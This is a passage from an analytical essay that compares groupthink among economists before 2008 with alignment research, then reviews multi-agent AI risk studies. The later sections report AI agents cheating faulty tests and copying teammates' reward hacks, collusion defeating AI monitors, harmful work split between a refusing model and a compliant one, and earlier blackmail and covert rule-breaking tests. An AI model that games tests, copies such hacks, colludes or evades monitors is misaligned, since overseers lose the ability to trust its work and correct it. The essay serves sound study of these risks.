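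The counts mostly support the reply. Some alignment researchers try to prove theorems about ideal reasoners while others search for deception inside a neural network, so the field doesn't rely on one main model. But Kitcher's calculation assumed that the two approaches fail independently, and having different names or methods doesn't guarantee that they do.

Suppose both approaches depend on the same assumption, which has a 70 percent chance of being true. If it is true, the popular approach works with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.357. Their overall chances are then 56 and 25 percent, as before. But the chance that at least one works is now

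0.7 × [1 − (0.2 × 0.643)] = 0.61

Splitting the researchers now raises the chance of success from 60 percent to only 61, instead of 67. Even a hundred more approaches that share the assumption could not raise it above 70 percent. A community that wants protection against being wrong therefore has to count how many different assumptions its agendas rest on, as well as how many agendas it has.

The review's website lists the assumptions behind each agenda, and some of the lists are identical. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Inoculation prompting* (2025) describes a training method in which developers openly ask for mild misbehaviour so that the model doesn't learn to misbehave more generally. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Inference-time* (2025) covers steering, which changes a model's internal signals while it runs. The two entries give the same assumptions word for word,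 although the techniques are quite different. They include the assumptions that the model has not acquired goals of its own through training, would find it hard to deceive people without practice, and has concepts that resemble human ones. Arb Research may have copied the list from a broader category, so it is weak evidence of what the researchers themselves believe.

Agendas also cluster around certain problems. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Orthodox Problems* (2025) matches research agendas to a list of core difficulties drawn up in 2023. It counts 24 agendas that could help with specifying human values, but only 6 that could help make a system accept correction or shutdown.

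Alignment researchers do disagree, though, about whether AI systems will deceive people. The review lists 22 works on AI control, which allows for the possibility that systems have bad aims. If the agendas that rely more on AI systems being honest turn out to be wrong about deception, control would not fail for the same reason. Before 2008, macroeconomics had no comparable group near the centre of the field that assumed a panic could happen at any time.

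The assumptions most likely to cause trouble are therefore those that both trusting and suspicious researchers hold. One is that future systems will be built similarly enough to today's for present methods to still work. Techniques for reading or steering a network's internal signals may not work on very different hardware, and a small research agenda with seven listed works starts from that worry. Another is that researchers can learn most of what matters by studying one system at a time, as most of the frameworks described earlier assume.

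Progress within these shared assumptions can look like progress on the whole problem. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) argues that models have become more aligned as they have become more capable, on several measures including how well they follow their developers' written specifications. It adds that this improvement is not enough for the higher stakes, a much less optimistic assessment than Blanchard's of macroeconomics in 2008. But scores for following a specification can keep rising while something the specification doesn't cover gets worse.

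AE Studio, which came to alignment from work on brain-computer interfaces, has made the most explicit case for spreading effort more widely. It argues that researchers have explored only a small part of the possible approaches, and that the popular ones may be better than similar approaches without being the best overall. If so, a range of unusual projects would explore more of the possibilities. Its proposals include copying the mechanisms behind human empathy and using brain signals to train AI.

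This is a good argument for exploring neglected ideas, but it doesn't show that any particular one is promising, since researchers neglect some ideas because they are bad. Kitcher's test is whether moving one researcher to the unpopular approach would help it more than it would hurt the popular one. Hundreds of people work on iterative alignment and fewer than 20 on some of the alternatives, so many small agendas could pass that test even if each is unlikely to succeed. The strongest candidates are those that would still work if a common assumption turned out to be false.

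### When AI does the research

Most of the best AI systems come from a few companies, so their large role in alignment research could reduce variety even while the number of papers grows. Suppose N researchers each estimate how dangerous something is, and the errors of any two of them have a correlation of ρ. Averaging their estimates is only as good as averaging the estimates of this many independent researchers:

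N / [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

If the correlation between researchers' errors is 0.1, 1,000 researchers are equivalent to about ten independent ones. If they all rely on the same AI for ideas and the correlation rises to 0.3, that number falls to about three. These correlations are invented, but the formula shows that adding researchers hardly helps once their errors are similar. There is some evidence that different companies' models make similar errors.

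Copies of one AI system also lack the two things that preserved variety in Zollman's model, because they start with much the same opinions and can share results immediately. They can run very large experiments, so they are unlikely to abandon a good idea through bad luck. But like Palmer with his stain, they could all miss the same thing for the same reason, and repeating the experiment would only make them more confident.

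But AI could also make it easier than ever to pursue a variety of approaches. A young economist who spent five years studying bank runs in the 1990s risked her career, a risk that AI systems don't face. A research director could give a fifth of the available computing power to unpopular approaches and instruct the systems to reject an assumption that everybody else accepts. Kitcher's best division of labour would then depend on the director rather than on finding people willing to be wrong in public. The director would have to fund work that usually fails and know which assumptions the popular approaches share.

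## Groupthink, career incentives and ignored warnings

People who pursue an unpopular idea can protect a field from its mistakes only if the field's advice reflects what they learn. Before 2008, several economists saw parts of the coming trouble and told central bankers in person, but the field's advice hardly changed. The Federal Reserve's transcripts and an inquiry at the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which monitors the world economy and lends to countries in difficulty, help explain why.

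### A warning at Jackson Hole

At their annual meeting in Jackson Hole, Wyoming, in August 2005, central bankers and economists looked back on Alan Greenspan's eighteen years as chair of the Fed. Raghuram Rajan presented a paper there titled *Has Financial Development Made the World Riskier?* (Rajan, 2005). He was then the IMF's chief economist, but said he was giving his personal views.

Rajan's argument began with how bankers and fund managers are paid. In the 1950s and 1960s bank managers earned largely fixed salaries, and a bad bet could start a run, so they were cautious. Modern fund managers gain a lot from high returns and lose less from poor ones, and investors judge them against their peers. Rajan thought this encouraged them to take tail risks, which are small chances of very large losses, because these are easy to hide. Suppose a manager guarantees a loan for a fee of $1 a year,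 and each year there is a 4 percent chance that the borrower defaults and she has to pay $30. She loses $0.20 a year on average, but she has an 82 percent chance of showing five years of steady profit. The same incentives encourage herding. A manager who buys what her peers buy can't fall far behind them, and if they all lose money together she can blame the crash and find another job.

Rajan also doubted that banks could steady the system in a crisis, as they had in 1998. They had sold many of their simpler loans but kept the riskiest part of what they packaged, and they now depended on markets staying open. He thought all this might have created "a greater (albeit still small) probability of a catastrophic meltdown". He suggested, among other things, that fund managers should keep part of their pay invested in their own funds until a year after they left.

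Donald Kohn, a Fed governor, replied the same morning. In *Comments on Raghuram G. Rajan's Paper* (Kohn 2005), he defended what he called the Greenspan doctrine, which holds that private firms protecting their own interests usually contain risk better than regulators can. His evidence was that output and inflation had been unusually steady for twenty years, and that lenders had kept lending between 2001 and 2003 even as share prices plunged and defaults rose. Option prices, too, showed that investors expected calm markets. He also thought asset managers' employers would not let them gamble with the firm's reputation, because the employers were in business for the long term.

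Kohn's answer was serious, but most of it relied on the calm, and Rajan had just explained why calm is poor evidence about tail risk. Rajan had also pointed out that a fall in share prices may do less harm than a shock to credit. Option prices were even weaker evidence, because they reflect what investors believe, and Rajan's complaint was that managers were hiding risks from investors. Kohn did concede that people might overestimate the economy's stability.

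Others were less polite. In the interview *Raghuram Rajan*, Walker recalls that Larry Summers, a former Treasury secretary, called the speech's premise "slightly Luddite". Rajan says economists had convinced themselves that "the smartest guys in the room" had worked out how to manage the risks. He also remembers two people from private firms at the meeting asking to be stopped from taking those risks. This is one man's memory of an argument in which later events proved him right, though Kohn's text, written at the time, supports the main point.

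Claudio Borio and William White, of the Bank for International Settlements, had brought a related warning to Jackson Hole two years before Rajan. They argued that dangerous credit booms can develop while inflation is low. *What Were They Thinking?* (Golub, Kaya and Reay, 2015), a study of the Fed before the crisis, lists Borio and White's paper among the warnings that regulators did not take seriously enough. The audience's response is less well documented than the response to Rajan, but the Fed's leaders had a considered position against the argument. Bernanke and Mark Gertler had argued in academic papers that central banks should concentrate on inflation and not try to correct asset prices. Greenspan agreed, and he believed that the Fed could clean up after a bubble burst, as it seemed to have done in 2001. But Golub and colleagues point out in a summary for VoxEU that the 2001 bust had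 not involved the borrowing and repackaged loans that made 2008 so destructive.

### Inside the Federal Reserve

The Federal Open Market Committee sets American interest rates, and the Fed publishes full transcripts of its meetings five years later. Golub and colleagues used software to count words in the transcripts for 2003 to 2007. Words connected with inflation usually came up hundreds of times in a meeting. Until 2007, participants hardly mentioned subprime mortgages, which are loans to borrowers with poor credit, or the new securities that repackaged or insured them.

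A word count can show that members rarely discussed a subject, but not that they were unaware of it. They had discussed housing at length in June 2005, two months before Rajan's speech. One staff economist told them houses might be overpriced by as much as 20 percent. Another thought ordinary economic causes could explain the prices. Governor Susan Bies asked where market discipline would come from if lenders could pass the risk of bad loans to someone else.

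Governor Edward Gramlich, one of the few people at the Fed who had already drawn attention to abuses in subprime lending, said rising foreclosures among people with low incomes were a big problem "in certain neighborhoods". His warning had reached the top of the Fed, but it was about poor borrowers and their neighborhoods. Nobody connected their defaults to the firms that had borrowed short-term to hold their mortgages, and without that connection a committee that sets one interest rate for the whole country had little reason to act. By the end of the second day, even Bies said she was not overly concerned. She pointed to banks' record profits and "a huge cushion", but that cushion belonged to the regulated banks, and the later run was on shadow banks.

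The Fed had also had an earlier warning in 1998, when Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund run by famous finance theorists, nearly collapsed with more than fifteen institutions heavily exposed to it. The Fed arranged for a group of banks to rescue the fund. Governor Laurence Meyer told the committee that it should study the episode, and complained that reporters had known more about the fund than he did. Over the next eight years, members mentioned the fund in meetings twice, both times in passing. It appears in 12 of the 14,253 documents the Fed produced between 1998 and 2008.

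Golub and colleagues considered four explanations for the lack of concern. They found no evidence that the financial industry had corrupted Fed officials, but they admit that public documents would be unlikely to contain any. They think it plausible that officials had come to see finance much as bankers did, which they call cognitive capture. Free-market ideology is part of the explanation but too simple by itself, because Greenspan himself had warned about derivatives in 2005 and most members accepted that bubbles could happen.

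Academic models influenced members indirectly, through the staff's forecasts. Members seldom mentioned theories, and between 1996 and 2007 they never mentioned the efficient markets hypothesis, the idea that prices already reflect what is known. But the staff's forecasts came from a model in which house prices affected the economy mainly by making consumers feel richer or poorer. Between 2005 and 2007, more than 60 percent of members' references to the staff's forecast document were supportive. In September 2007 the Fed's research director admitted that much of what had happened in financial markets "doesn't even directly feed into our models".

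They give most weight to the fourth explanation, the routine of the committee's meetings. Members spoke in turn for about five minutes each, so a worrying remark seldom got a reply. After Bies asked about the new markets for mortgage securities at a meeting in September 2005, Greenspan suggested a coffee break. The Fed's bank supervisors took part in only four of the committee's nearly one hundred meetings between 1996 and 2007. Every meeting also had to end with a decision about one interest rate and the exact wording of the announcement.

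Open dissent on the Fed's rate-setting committee also became rare. Figures in Calomiris (2020) imply that Fed governors cast 204 dissenting votes from 1957 to 1993 and only four in the following twenty years, because they increasingly settled their differences before the meeting. These votes were about interest rates, so they are evidence of a habit of unanimity, but not evidence that governors suppressed worries about banks.

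Fligstein, Brundage and Schultz (2017), in *Seeing Like the Fed*, blame macroeconomics itself more directly. They argue that the committee made sense of the economy mainly through macroeconomics, and that members tended to interpret uncomfortable facts favourably. An earlier version, *Why the Federal Reserve Failed to See the Financial Crisis of 2008*, describes their analysis of the committee's transcripts from 2000 to 2008. They used topic modelling, in which a program finds groups of words that tend to occur together and estimates how much of each passage belongs to each group. Macroeconomic topics dominated throughout. Members discussed housing, subprime loans and mortgage securities, but in separate conversations that they never connected. Even after Lehman failed, members showed surprisingly little awareness that a serious economic collapse was under way.

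The two studies seem to disagree about theory, but Golub and colleagues counted explicit references, and an economist can reason within a theory without naming it. Neither study can show that training in macroeconomics kept the conversations separate, because a committee that sets interest rates would talk mostly about inflation and growth whatever its members had studied. It would help to know how a group of bank supervisors interpreted the same facts, but supervisors rarely attended the meetings.

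### Why IMF staff kept quiet

The IMF, Rajan's own institution, handled such warnings no better than the Fed. In 2011 its Independent Evaluation Office published a report on why the IMF had failed to warn clearly of the crisis. The report put much of the blame on groupthink among the IMF's macroeconomists, a close-knit group who seldom questioned their shared beliefs that markets would discipline financial firms and that crises were unlikely in rich countries.

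The evaluators did not accept missing data as a core reason for the IMF's failure to warn of the crisis. IMF staff had figures on credit growth, leverage and household debt, but they ignored or misread many of them. In April 2008 they estimated the financial sector's losses without any new access to data. Patchy data had also not stopped them from raising the alarm about poorer countries or praising the financial systems of some rich ones. Academic economists gave them little help. Levy, Mayer and Raviv (2022) analyzed 14,270 working papers by computer and concluded that scholars had studied crises too little before 2008.

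IMF staff found it uncomfortable to contradict the authorities in rich countries, who knew more about their own banks and employed large numbers of well-qualified economists. The evaluators write that the IMF was sometimes "in awe" of these authorities. Officials in some large countries, though not the United States, openly pressed staff to change their message, and one staff member described the final meetings in those countries as negotiations over language. Many staff also censored themselves because the IMF belongs to its member governments and the largest have the most say.

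The IMF's *Global Financial Stability Report* had described several of the risks, but in one survey almost half of the economists who worked on particular countries said they seldom or never used it. These economists undervalued their colleagues who specialised in finance, and did not always take the most experienced ones to the major financial centres. Other departments commented on draft reports after the authors had made up their minds. A warning could therefore circulate in one part of the IMF for years without affecting another part's advice to the United States.

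Several senior staff told the evaluators that strong contrary views could "ruin one's career", while nobody paid a price for a conventional assessment that turned out to be wrong. A small invented example shows how strong this incentive can be. Suppose an economist gains 1 if she warns of a crisis and it comes, and loses 1 if she warns and it doesn't. If she keeps quiet and a crisis comes, she loses K. With a probability p of a crisis, warning is worth p − (1 − p) to her and silence is worth −pK, so it pays to warn only if

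p > 1 / (2 + K)

If conformity is never punished, K is 0, and she keeps quiet unless a crisis is more likely than not. After a boom in both credit and asset prices, the historical chance of a crisis within three years is about 40 percent, so she would keep quiet even if she knew that figure. If she were punished as much for missing a crisis as for a false alarm, K would be 1, the threshold would drop to one-third, and she would speak up. Rajan's fund managers had much the same reason to copy their peers.

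The IMF evaluation relies heavily on interviews and surveys conducted after the crash, when staff had a motive to say they had seen trouble coming but felt unable to speak up. The evaluators say they ranked the causes by subjective judgement. Their findings about data are more reliable because they concern what staff published at the time.

### Worrying about a different crisis

In the early 2000s, many macroeconomists expected a crisis. The United States was running large trade and budget deficits, and Asian governments were accumulating trillions of dollars in American assets. These economists thought that if those governments suddenly sold, the dollar would plunge and American interest rates would jump. The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Macroeconomics Predicted the Wrong Crisis* argues that this scenario distracted influential economists from the big banks' balance sheets. China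 did not sell, and when panic came, investors rushed to buy American government debt, which strengthened the dollar.

According to the essay, economists made this mistake partly because they studied the net flow of money between countries, which mirrors the balance of trade. Suppose a German bank borrows 100 from American investors for three months and spends it on American mortgage securities. The net flow is zero, because 100 leaves the United States and 100 comes back. But the bank now has to renew a debt of 100 every three months, and it can fail in the same way as the shadow banks. The debts disappear from the net figures much as they do in a model with one representative household. The figures economists watched therefore showed China's huge net claims but not the enormous sums that banks in London, Frankfurt and New York could lend to one another.

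The IMF's Independent Evaluation Office found that IMF staff also treated a disorderly fall in the dollar as the key risk to global stability, and that they largely ignored evidence of other risks. A 2007 decision about how the IMF should monitor its members reinforced this focus by directing staff's attention to exchange rates.

These economists' worry was reasonable, and their warnings may have helped to prevent the crisis they feared, because American officials took great care to reassure Beijing. But the worry took up the attention that the profession had for possible disasters, and economists who were busy with one danger could feel vigilant while missing another.

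### The same pressures in alignment research

The dollar scare is probably more instructive for alignment researchers than Greenspan's optimism, because they already take the possibility of disaster seriously. Some of the conditions that the IMF evaluators described also exist in alignment research, though the evidence is much thinner. Much of what follows comes from interviews in *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, a late 2025 article in Transformer. Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Coefficient Giving also funds much of the research that the article criticises, so even the field's critics can depend on the same funder.

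Many alignment researchers work for the companies whose products they study. An anonymous former OpenAI employee described an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who searched papers for unflattering implications. The employee said that most comments from outside the research team were about how a finding would look, and that this affected which projects people were willing to start. If that is common, it will be hard to detect, because studies that are never started leave no rejected drafts. A former OpenAI researcher also told Transformer that claims about how good AI will be had to clear "a much, much lower bar" than claims about its downsides. Jacob Hilton, who worked there from 2018 to 2023, remembers being fairly well insulated from commercial pressure but suspects that this would be harder now.

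These are a few people's accounts of one company. An anonymous survey asking researchers at several companies which projects they had dropped, and why, would be far better evidence. Some evidence points the other way. Anthropic published the experiment in which its own Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail, and OpenAI worked with Apollo Research on tests in which its o3 model covertly broke rules. But some alarming results may suit a company. Transformer accuses AI companies of "safety-washing", in which their leaders warn of catastrophe and then present themselves as the right people to build the technology safely. If so, a company might find it easier to publish a finding that its system is frighteningly capable than one that makes the company look careless.

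Researchers outside AI companies defer to them much as IMF staff deferred to national authorities, partly because those authorities had the banking data. AI companies have the strongest models, and David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, says many researchers feel they have to work in industry to study these models. Lack of access may be a real obstacle for outside researchers, though it was not for the IMF.

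Nonprofits avoid the companies' review but need donors. Many of these donors have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the causes where money does the most good and that took up AI risk early. Coefficient Giving alone has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on the transition to very powerful AI. Donors from the same circle also fund programmes that train new alignment researchers. Donors can influence a field without forbidding anything, because applicants can guess what they like. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, calls the recent enthusiasm for mechanistic interpretability "misguided" and attributes it to Anthropic's leaders and "associated grantmakers". This is one critic's opinion of their motives. Google DeepMind was cutting back some of its work on the subject around the time he was quoted, so at least one large employer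 was willing to move away from a popular approach.

Like most people in machine learning, alignment researchers now publish mainly online. Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, points out that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which is a long time in AI. Some researchers post their work first, or only, on LessWrong, a forum popular with people who worry about AI risk. Its offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum, admits new members only once existing ones trust them. Krueger reported in 2023 that researchers outside universities gave "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me" as one reason for not publishing in the usual places.

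Skipping formal review probably matters less than it seems, since conference reviewers are overworked and some use ChatGPT to do their reviews, while discussion on the forums can be quick and detailed. But anonymous reviewers are less likely than friends to share the author's premises. Language-processing researchers complain that newcomers to interpretability keep rediscovering existing methods, which, unlike most complaints in the article, could be checked by comparing papers. IMF reports had a similar failing, rarely citing outside analysts who had described the growing risks.

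Social ties within the field make it even harder to separate friends from reviewers. Many alignment researchers live in London or around San Francisco, and their colleagues are often their friends, housemates or partners. METR, a nonprofit that tests the leading companies' models, was founded by someone from one of those companies and has hired several researchers from them. Transformer's sources generally thought that people handled such conflicts in good faith. Golub and colleagues don't attribute the Fed's failings to bad faith either.

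In a 2025 paper quoted by Transformer, researchers warned that studies of scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues its own aims, are at risk of groupthink. They compared these studies to the ape-language research of the 1970s, in which scientists read too much into the animals' behavior. They also noted that most scheming papers come from a small, overlapping set of authors who already expected very powerful AI soon. This bias would be towards alarm, unlike the Fed's, but an alarmed group can still neglect other dangers. The fear of a single deceptive system resembles the fear of a dollar collapse in that it is plausible, serious and suited to researchers' existing methods, which mostly test one system at a time. The analogy doesn't show that the fear is exaggerated or that researchers have neglected anything in particular.

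However, alignment researchers disagree in public far more than IMF staff did. John Wentworth tells his colleagues that most of them work on what is easy. Krueger has explained on LessWrong why academics look down on the site. Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's research on aligning very powerful systems, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". A month later, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter asking for protection for staff who warn about risks. The four signatories who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names, which suggests they thought open criticism could harm them.

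Public argument is healthy, but it doesn't ensure that objections change the advice. Members of the Fed's committee argued too, and in June 2005 some of them raised the right concerns. To check whether objections have an effect at an AI company, someone would have to trace warnings from the researchers who first raised them to the people who decided on a release. Golub and colleagues could do this for the Fed because the law requires it to publish its records. AI companies publish test results but not transcripts of the meetings where they decide how to respond to them, so outsiders learn about internal warnings mainly from former employees.

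## Possible omission: interaction among many AI systems

Alignment researchers mostly study one AI system at a time, but companies increasingly run groups of AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own and share files and messages. Such a group might do harm even if every member would pass a safety test by itself. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) says that the "vast majority" of AI safety research has dealt with a single system. The Cooperative AI Foundation, which published the report, funds work on this subject and so has an interest in its importance. But *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin et al., 2025), by researchers at Google DeepMind, agrees. It lists training on human feedback, written constitutions and monitoring of a system's reasoning among the methods that researchers developed with one powerful system in mind.

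### Failures between systems

Hammond and colleagues sort the failures by what the agents want and whether people want them to cooperate. Agents that share a goal can still fail to coordinate. In one experiment, a language model trained on American driving rules moved right for an emergency vehicle, while one trained on Indian rules moved left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. Each model followed its own rules, so testing either one alone would have found nothing wrong.

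Agents with different goals can end up in conflict, which the report defines broadly as any outcome that could have been better for some of them and worse for none. In a test called GovSim, language models shared a lake, a pasture or a limited capacity to absorb pollution, and even the most advanced ones used up the resource in nearly half of the runs. Collusion is cooperation that people don't want. For example, pricing programs can learn to keep prices high without communicating. Alignment researchers have a particular reason to worry about collusion because they often use one AI system to monitor another, which fails if the two collude.

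Groups can also have abilities that no member has. Hammond and colleagues cite an experiment with a strong model that refuses harmful requests and a weaker one that doesn't. Neither model alone produced vulnerable code more than 3 percent of the time, but someone who divided the work between them succeeded 43 percent of the time. Small errors can also compound. When GPT-3.5 rewrote news articles repeatedly, the share of factual questions it could answer correctly from the text fell from 96 percent to under 60 percent by the eighth rewrite. Each rewrite lost only about 6 percent of the remaining answers, which might look acceptable in a test of one rewrite. GPT-3.5 is an old model and newer ones would probably lose less, but their losses would compound in the same way.

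### When copying spreads

Contagion is the easiest of these mechanisms to work through. Suppose an agent in a team finds a forbidden shortcut and saves its work in a shared file. Other agents read the file, and some of them use the shortcut in their own work, which further agents then read. If n agents see each example and each copies it with probability p, one cheat leads on average to

R = n × p

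new ones. Take an invented copying rate of 0.4. With two observers per agent, R is 0.8, so 100 cheats lead to 80 more, then 64, and the behaviour dies out after about 500 cheats in all. With three observers, R is 1.2. The 100 cheats lead to 120, then 144, and the tenth step alone adds about 620. The agents are equally inclined to cheat in both cases, and the only difference is one more reader per file. A test of an agent working alone measures neither n nor p.

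This assumes that the observers are always new, but a real team eventually runs out of agents who haven't seen the cheat. Even with three observers, a single first cheat dies out by chance 56 percent of the time, because all three may not copy it, or those who do may not be copied themselves. A company could therefore see one or two outbreaks die out and wrongly conclude that its agents were below the threshold, much as economists were too reassured by quiet decades.

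Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, derive a similar threshold for agents that write programs using earlier programs as examples. Only programs that pass an automatic check get handed on. Their growth factor is

R = kθ / u

where k is the number of examples each agent sees, θ is the chance that it cheats when exactly one of them contains a cheat, and u is its success rate when none does. Honest solutions dilute the cheats, so a high u slows the spread. If k is 5 and θ is 0.1, R is about 0.6 on problems that agents solve 80 percent of the time, but about 1.7 on problems they solve 30 percent of the time. Agents with the same willingness to cheat could thus be safe on easy work and not on hard work. The experiments showed this pattern. Over the full set of problems, honest solutions generally diluted the cheats.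 On hard ones, cheating grew along chains of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, for which Hu and colleagues estimated a factor above 1 when the examples included comments justifying the cheat.

### Cheating in teams of agents

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports the largest set of experiments on this, with 17 experiments and 20,111 agents. An agent here is one session of a model, counted again in each round it works, and 80 percent of the agents are from a single OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. Each agent received a programming problem with a set of tests, one of which was wrong, so correct code failed it. The instructions forbade tricks for getting past the tests and told agents who couldn't finish to stop and explain why. An agent could fail honestly or cheat by writing code that recognised the faulty test and returned the answer that test expected. When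 agents worked alone, 7 percent of them cheated.

Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16 with a shared file of their teammates' earlier code, which an automatic check had labelled accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work. This comparison may overstate the effect of seeing a cheat, because the cheats came from real teammates, and teams that had produced one were probably working on problems that invite cheating. Other experiments avoid this weakness by planting the cheat. One planted cheat raised the cheating rate from 44 to 96 percent for gpt-5.6-luna, and from 9 to 86 percent for the older gpt-4.1.

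The 44 percent is striking too, since those agents had no cheat to copy. Vaid traced it to a sentence in the team instructions saying that code that passed the visible tests would be accepted. Agents working alone cheated in 30 of 68 cases when given that sentence, while agents in a team cheated in 4 of 68 without it.

Rejecting the cheat helped only partly. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat (34 percent) cheated themselves. That is far below the rate for accepted cheats, but agents can still learn from rejected code how to get past the faulty test. Nobody has tested whether deleting it from the file would stop the copying. Warnings from honest teammates worked better if they came early. In one experiment with unlabelled work and a single cheater, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after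 one warning and 2 after two. Once the check had accepted a cheat, 82 percent of agents still cheated after a warning.

To test whether cheating could spread from one agent through a large organisation, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours. One planted agent always cheated, 64 always submitted correct code, and none of the code was labelled. On one problem, where the honest agents gave no warnings, the share of the other agents that cheated rose from 11 to 30 percent over three rounds. Across the networks, 44 percent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest.

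The 0.44 figure shouldn't be used as p in the formula above, because it isn't a rate per contact. An agent with at least one cheating neighbour may have had several. If it had three and copied each with a probability of 18 percent, it would cheat 45 percent of the time. Agents also saw their neighbours' work over several rounds, so contacts were often repeated. Multiplying 0.44 by six neighbours would give an R of 2.6, but cheating grew by a factor of only about 1.4 a round.

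Some agents cheated without copying anyone. In the first round after the planted cheat, about 21 agents in each network cheated, although only about six could see the planted cheater. Vaid found a likely reason in a separate experiment, where 14 percent of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail and none cheated when the file was empty.

Several results were negative. All 3,055 agents followed the rule on a second problem in the network experiment. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 trials in which it could see an accepted cheat. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were much more likely to cheat again on a new problem, but most of this difference disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only its predecessor's notes.

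### Other experiments, including some that found little

Hu and colleagues, at Meta and Duke University, trained small open-weight models until they cheated on coding tests, then showed the cheating models' code to other models. After seeing ten examples from one of them, Claude Opus 4.7 cheated 85 percent of the time, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and six of the eight open-weight models tested cheated less than 1 percent of the time. In Vaid's experiments, by contrast, the Anthropic model resisted, so neither study supports a general claim about which company's models are safer. A low rate can also mean that a model is unable to cheat in this way. GPT-5.5 cheated more once it received error reports, doing so in 25 percent of the cases where its first attempt had failed.

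*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents also pass on ideas that, unlike cheating on a test, are no use to them, such as a devotion to whales or a belief in AI supremacy. The researchers generated many versions of each message and kept those that spread best. Some survived ten successive meetings between agents, even though the researchers wiped the agents' memories each time and left only their files. But harmful ideas spread less well than harmless ones, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to take part, and a short warning in an agent's instructions made it almost completely immune. The messages also largely failed to spread on a simulated social network. The researchers call the risk "real but currently limited".

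A fair test like this can show that a mechanism has only a small effect, at least for now. Its weakness is that the researchers had to invent the ideas. Will Anderson of the Cooperative AI Foundation suggests that the modest results may partly reflect how hard it is to guess which ideas would spread among real agents (Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*).

Groups can also get stuck in a position that their members wouldn't choose if they started from an even split. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, told each agent in a group of 50 which of two opinions, A or B, every other agent held, and asked for its own. Write m for the share holding A minus the share holding B. The probability that an agent chose A was close to

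P = ½[1 + tanh(β(m + h))]

where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1, β measures how strongly the agent follows the majority, and h measures its own leaning towards A.

With the invented values β = 2 and h = 0.1, an agent facing an even split chooses A 60 percent of the time, and a group that starts evenly divided ends up almost entirely choosing A. But if fewer than about 40 percent choose A at the start, conformity outweighs the agents' leaning towards A, and the group settles with more than 95 percent choosing B. The agents in the two groups are identical, so nobody could tell from testing one of them where its group would end up.

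More than 60 percent of the roughly 100 pairs of opinions could trap a group of Google's Gemma 3 27B agents in this way, compared with about 30 percent for ChatGPT. Other pairs could not. For example, groups of Gemma agents choosing between renewable energy and fossil fuels always came back to renewables. De Marzo and colleagues call a group "misaligned" when it holds the opposite of the opinion it would reach from an even start, which need not be harmful. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) reports that interaction can strengthen a model's biases, override them or create new ones, and that these effects don't grow in proportion to the number of agents. A test with five agents may therefore be a poor guide to how 500 will behave.

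### How far the bank run is a guide

In a bank run, as in these experiments, what one participant does depends on what the others do, and a small change can change the whole group's behavior. De Marzo's groups have two stable outcomes under the same rules, as the shadow banks did. But the agents have no balance sheets, no debts to renew and no assets to sell in a hurry. A lender who stays while everyone else leaves loses her money, whereas an honest agent in Vaid's experiments is no worse off when its teammates cheat. The agents seem to copy their teammates' cheating because the example shows them how to do it, or because its acceptance suggests that cheating is allowed.

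This affects which remedies would work. Deposit insurance has no counterpart here, because an agent that copies a trick has no loss to insure against. Its developer would instead have to hide the example, warn the agent or fix the test. A monitor would also have some time to interrupt the copying, because it has to spread from agent to agent, whereas a run can start everywhere at once if lenders merely expect one another to refuse to lend.

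GovSim is closer to a run because every fish one agent takes leaves fewer for the rest, so an agent that expects the others to overfish has a reason to take more now. A true run could happen if agents someday borrow and trade on a large scale, but none of these experiments tests for one.

Tomašev and colleagues nevertheless borrow several safeguards from finance. They think an AI with the full range of human abilities might first appear as a "patchwork" of specialised agents that delegate work to one another, and that no single developer could test the whole. They base this partly on how unreliable single agents were at long tasks in 2025. Agents have since become much better at such tasks, but a network of them would need safeguards even if each one were highly capable.

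They propose four layers of protection: rules for the market in which agents deal with one another, minimum safety standards for each agent, monitoring of the whole network, and outside regulation. The market would be a sandbox economy, an idea from *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), in which designers control how much can pass between the agents and the real economy. Circuit breakers, like those on stock exchanges, would slow or halt activity when it showed signs of escalating out of control. Small charges on each interaction would discourage floods of messages, and agents would put up deposits and lose them if they misbehaved.

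Some of these measures make sense given the arithmetic of contagion. Limits on which agents can reach one another reduce n, and a circuit breaker gives people time to act before many more steps have passed. But Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that a market is useful only if it affects the outside world, and that every connection to that world is a possible leak. Careful agents may also be slower and more expensive, and lose business to careless ones. Tomašev and colleagues want people to build and test prototypes in narrow settings first.

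### Is it a blind spot?

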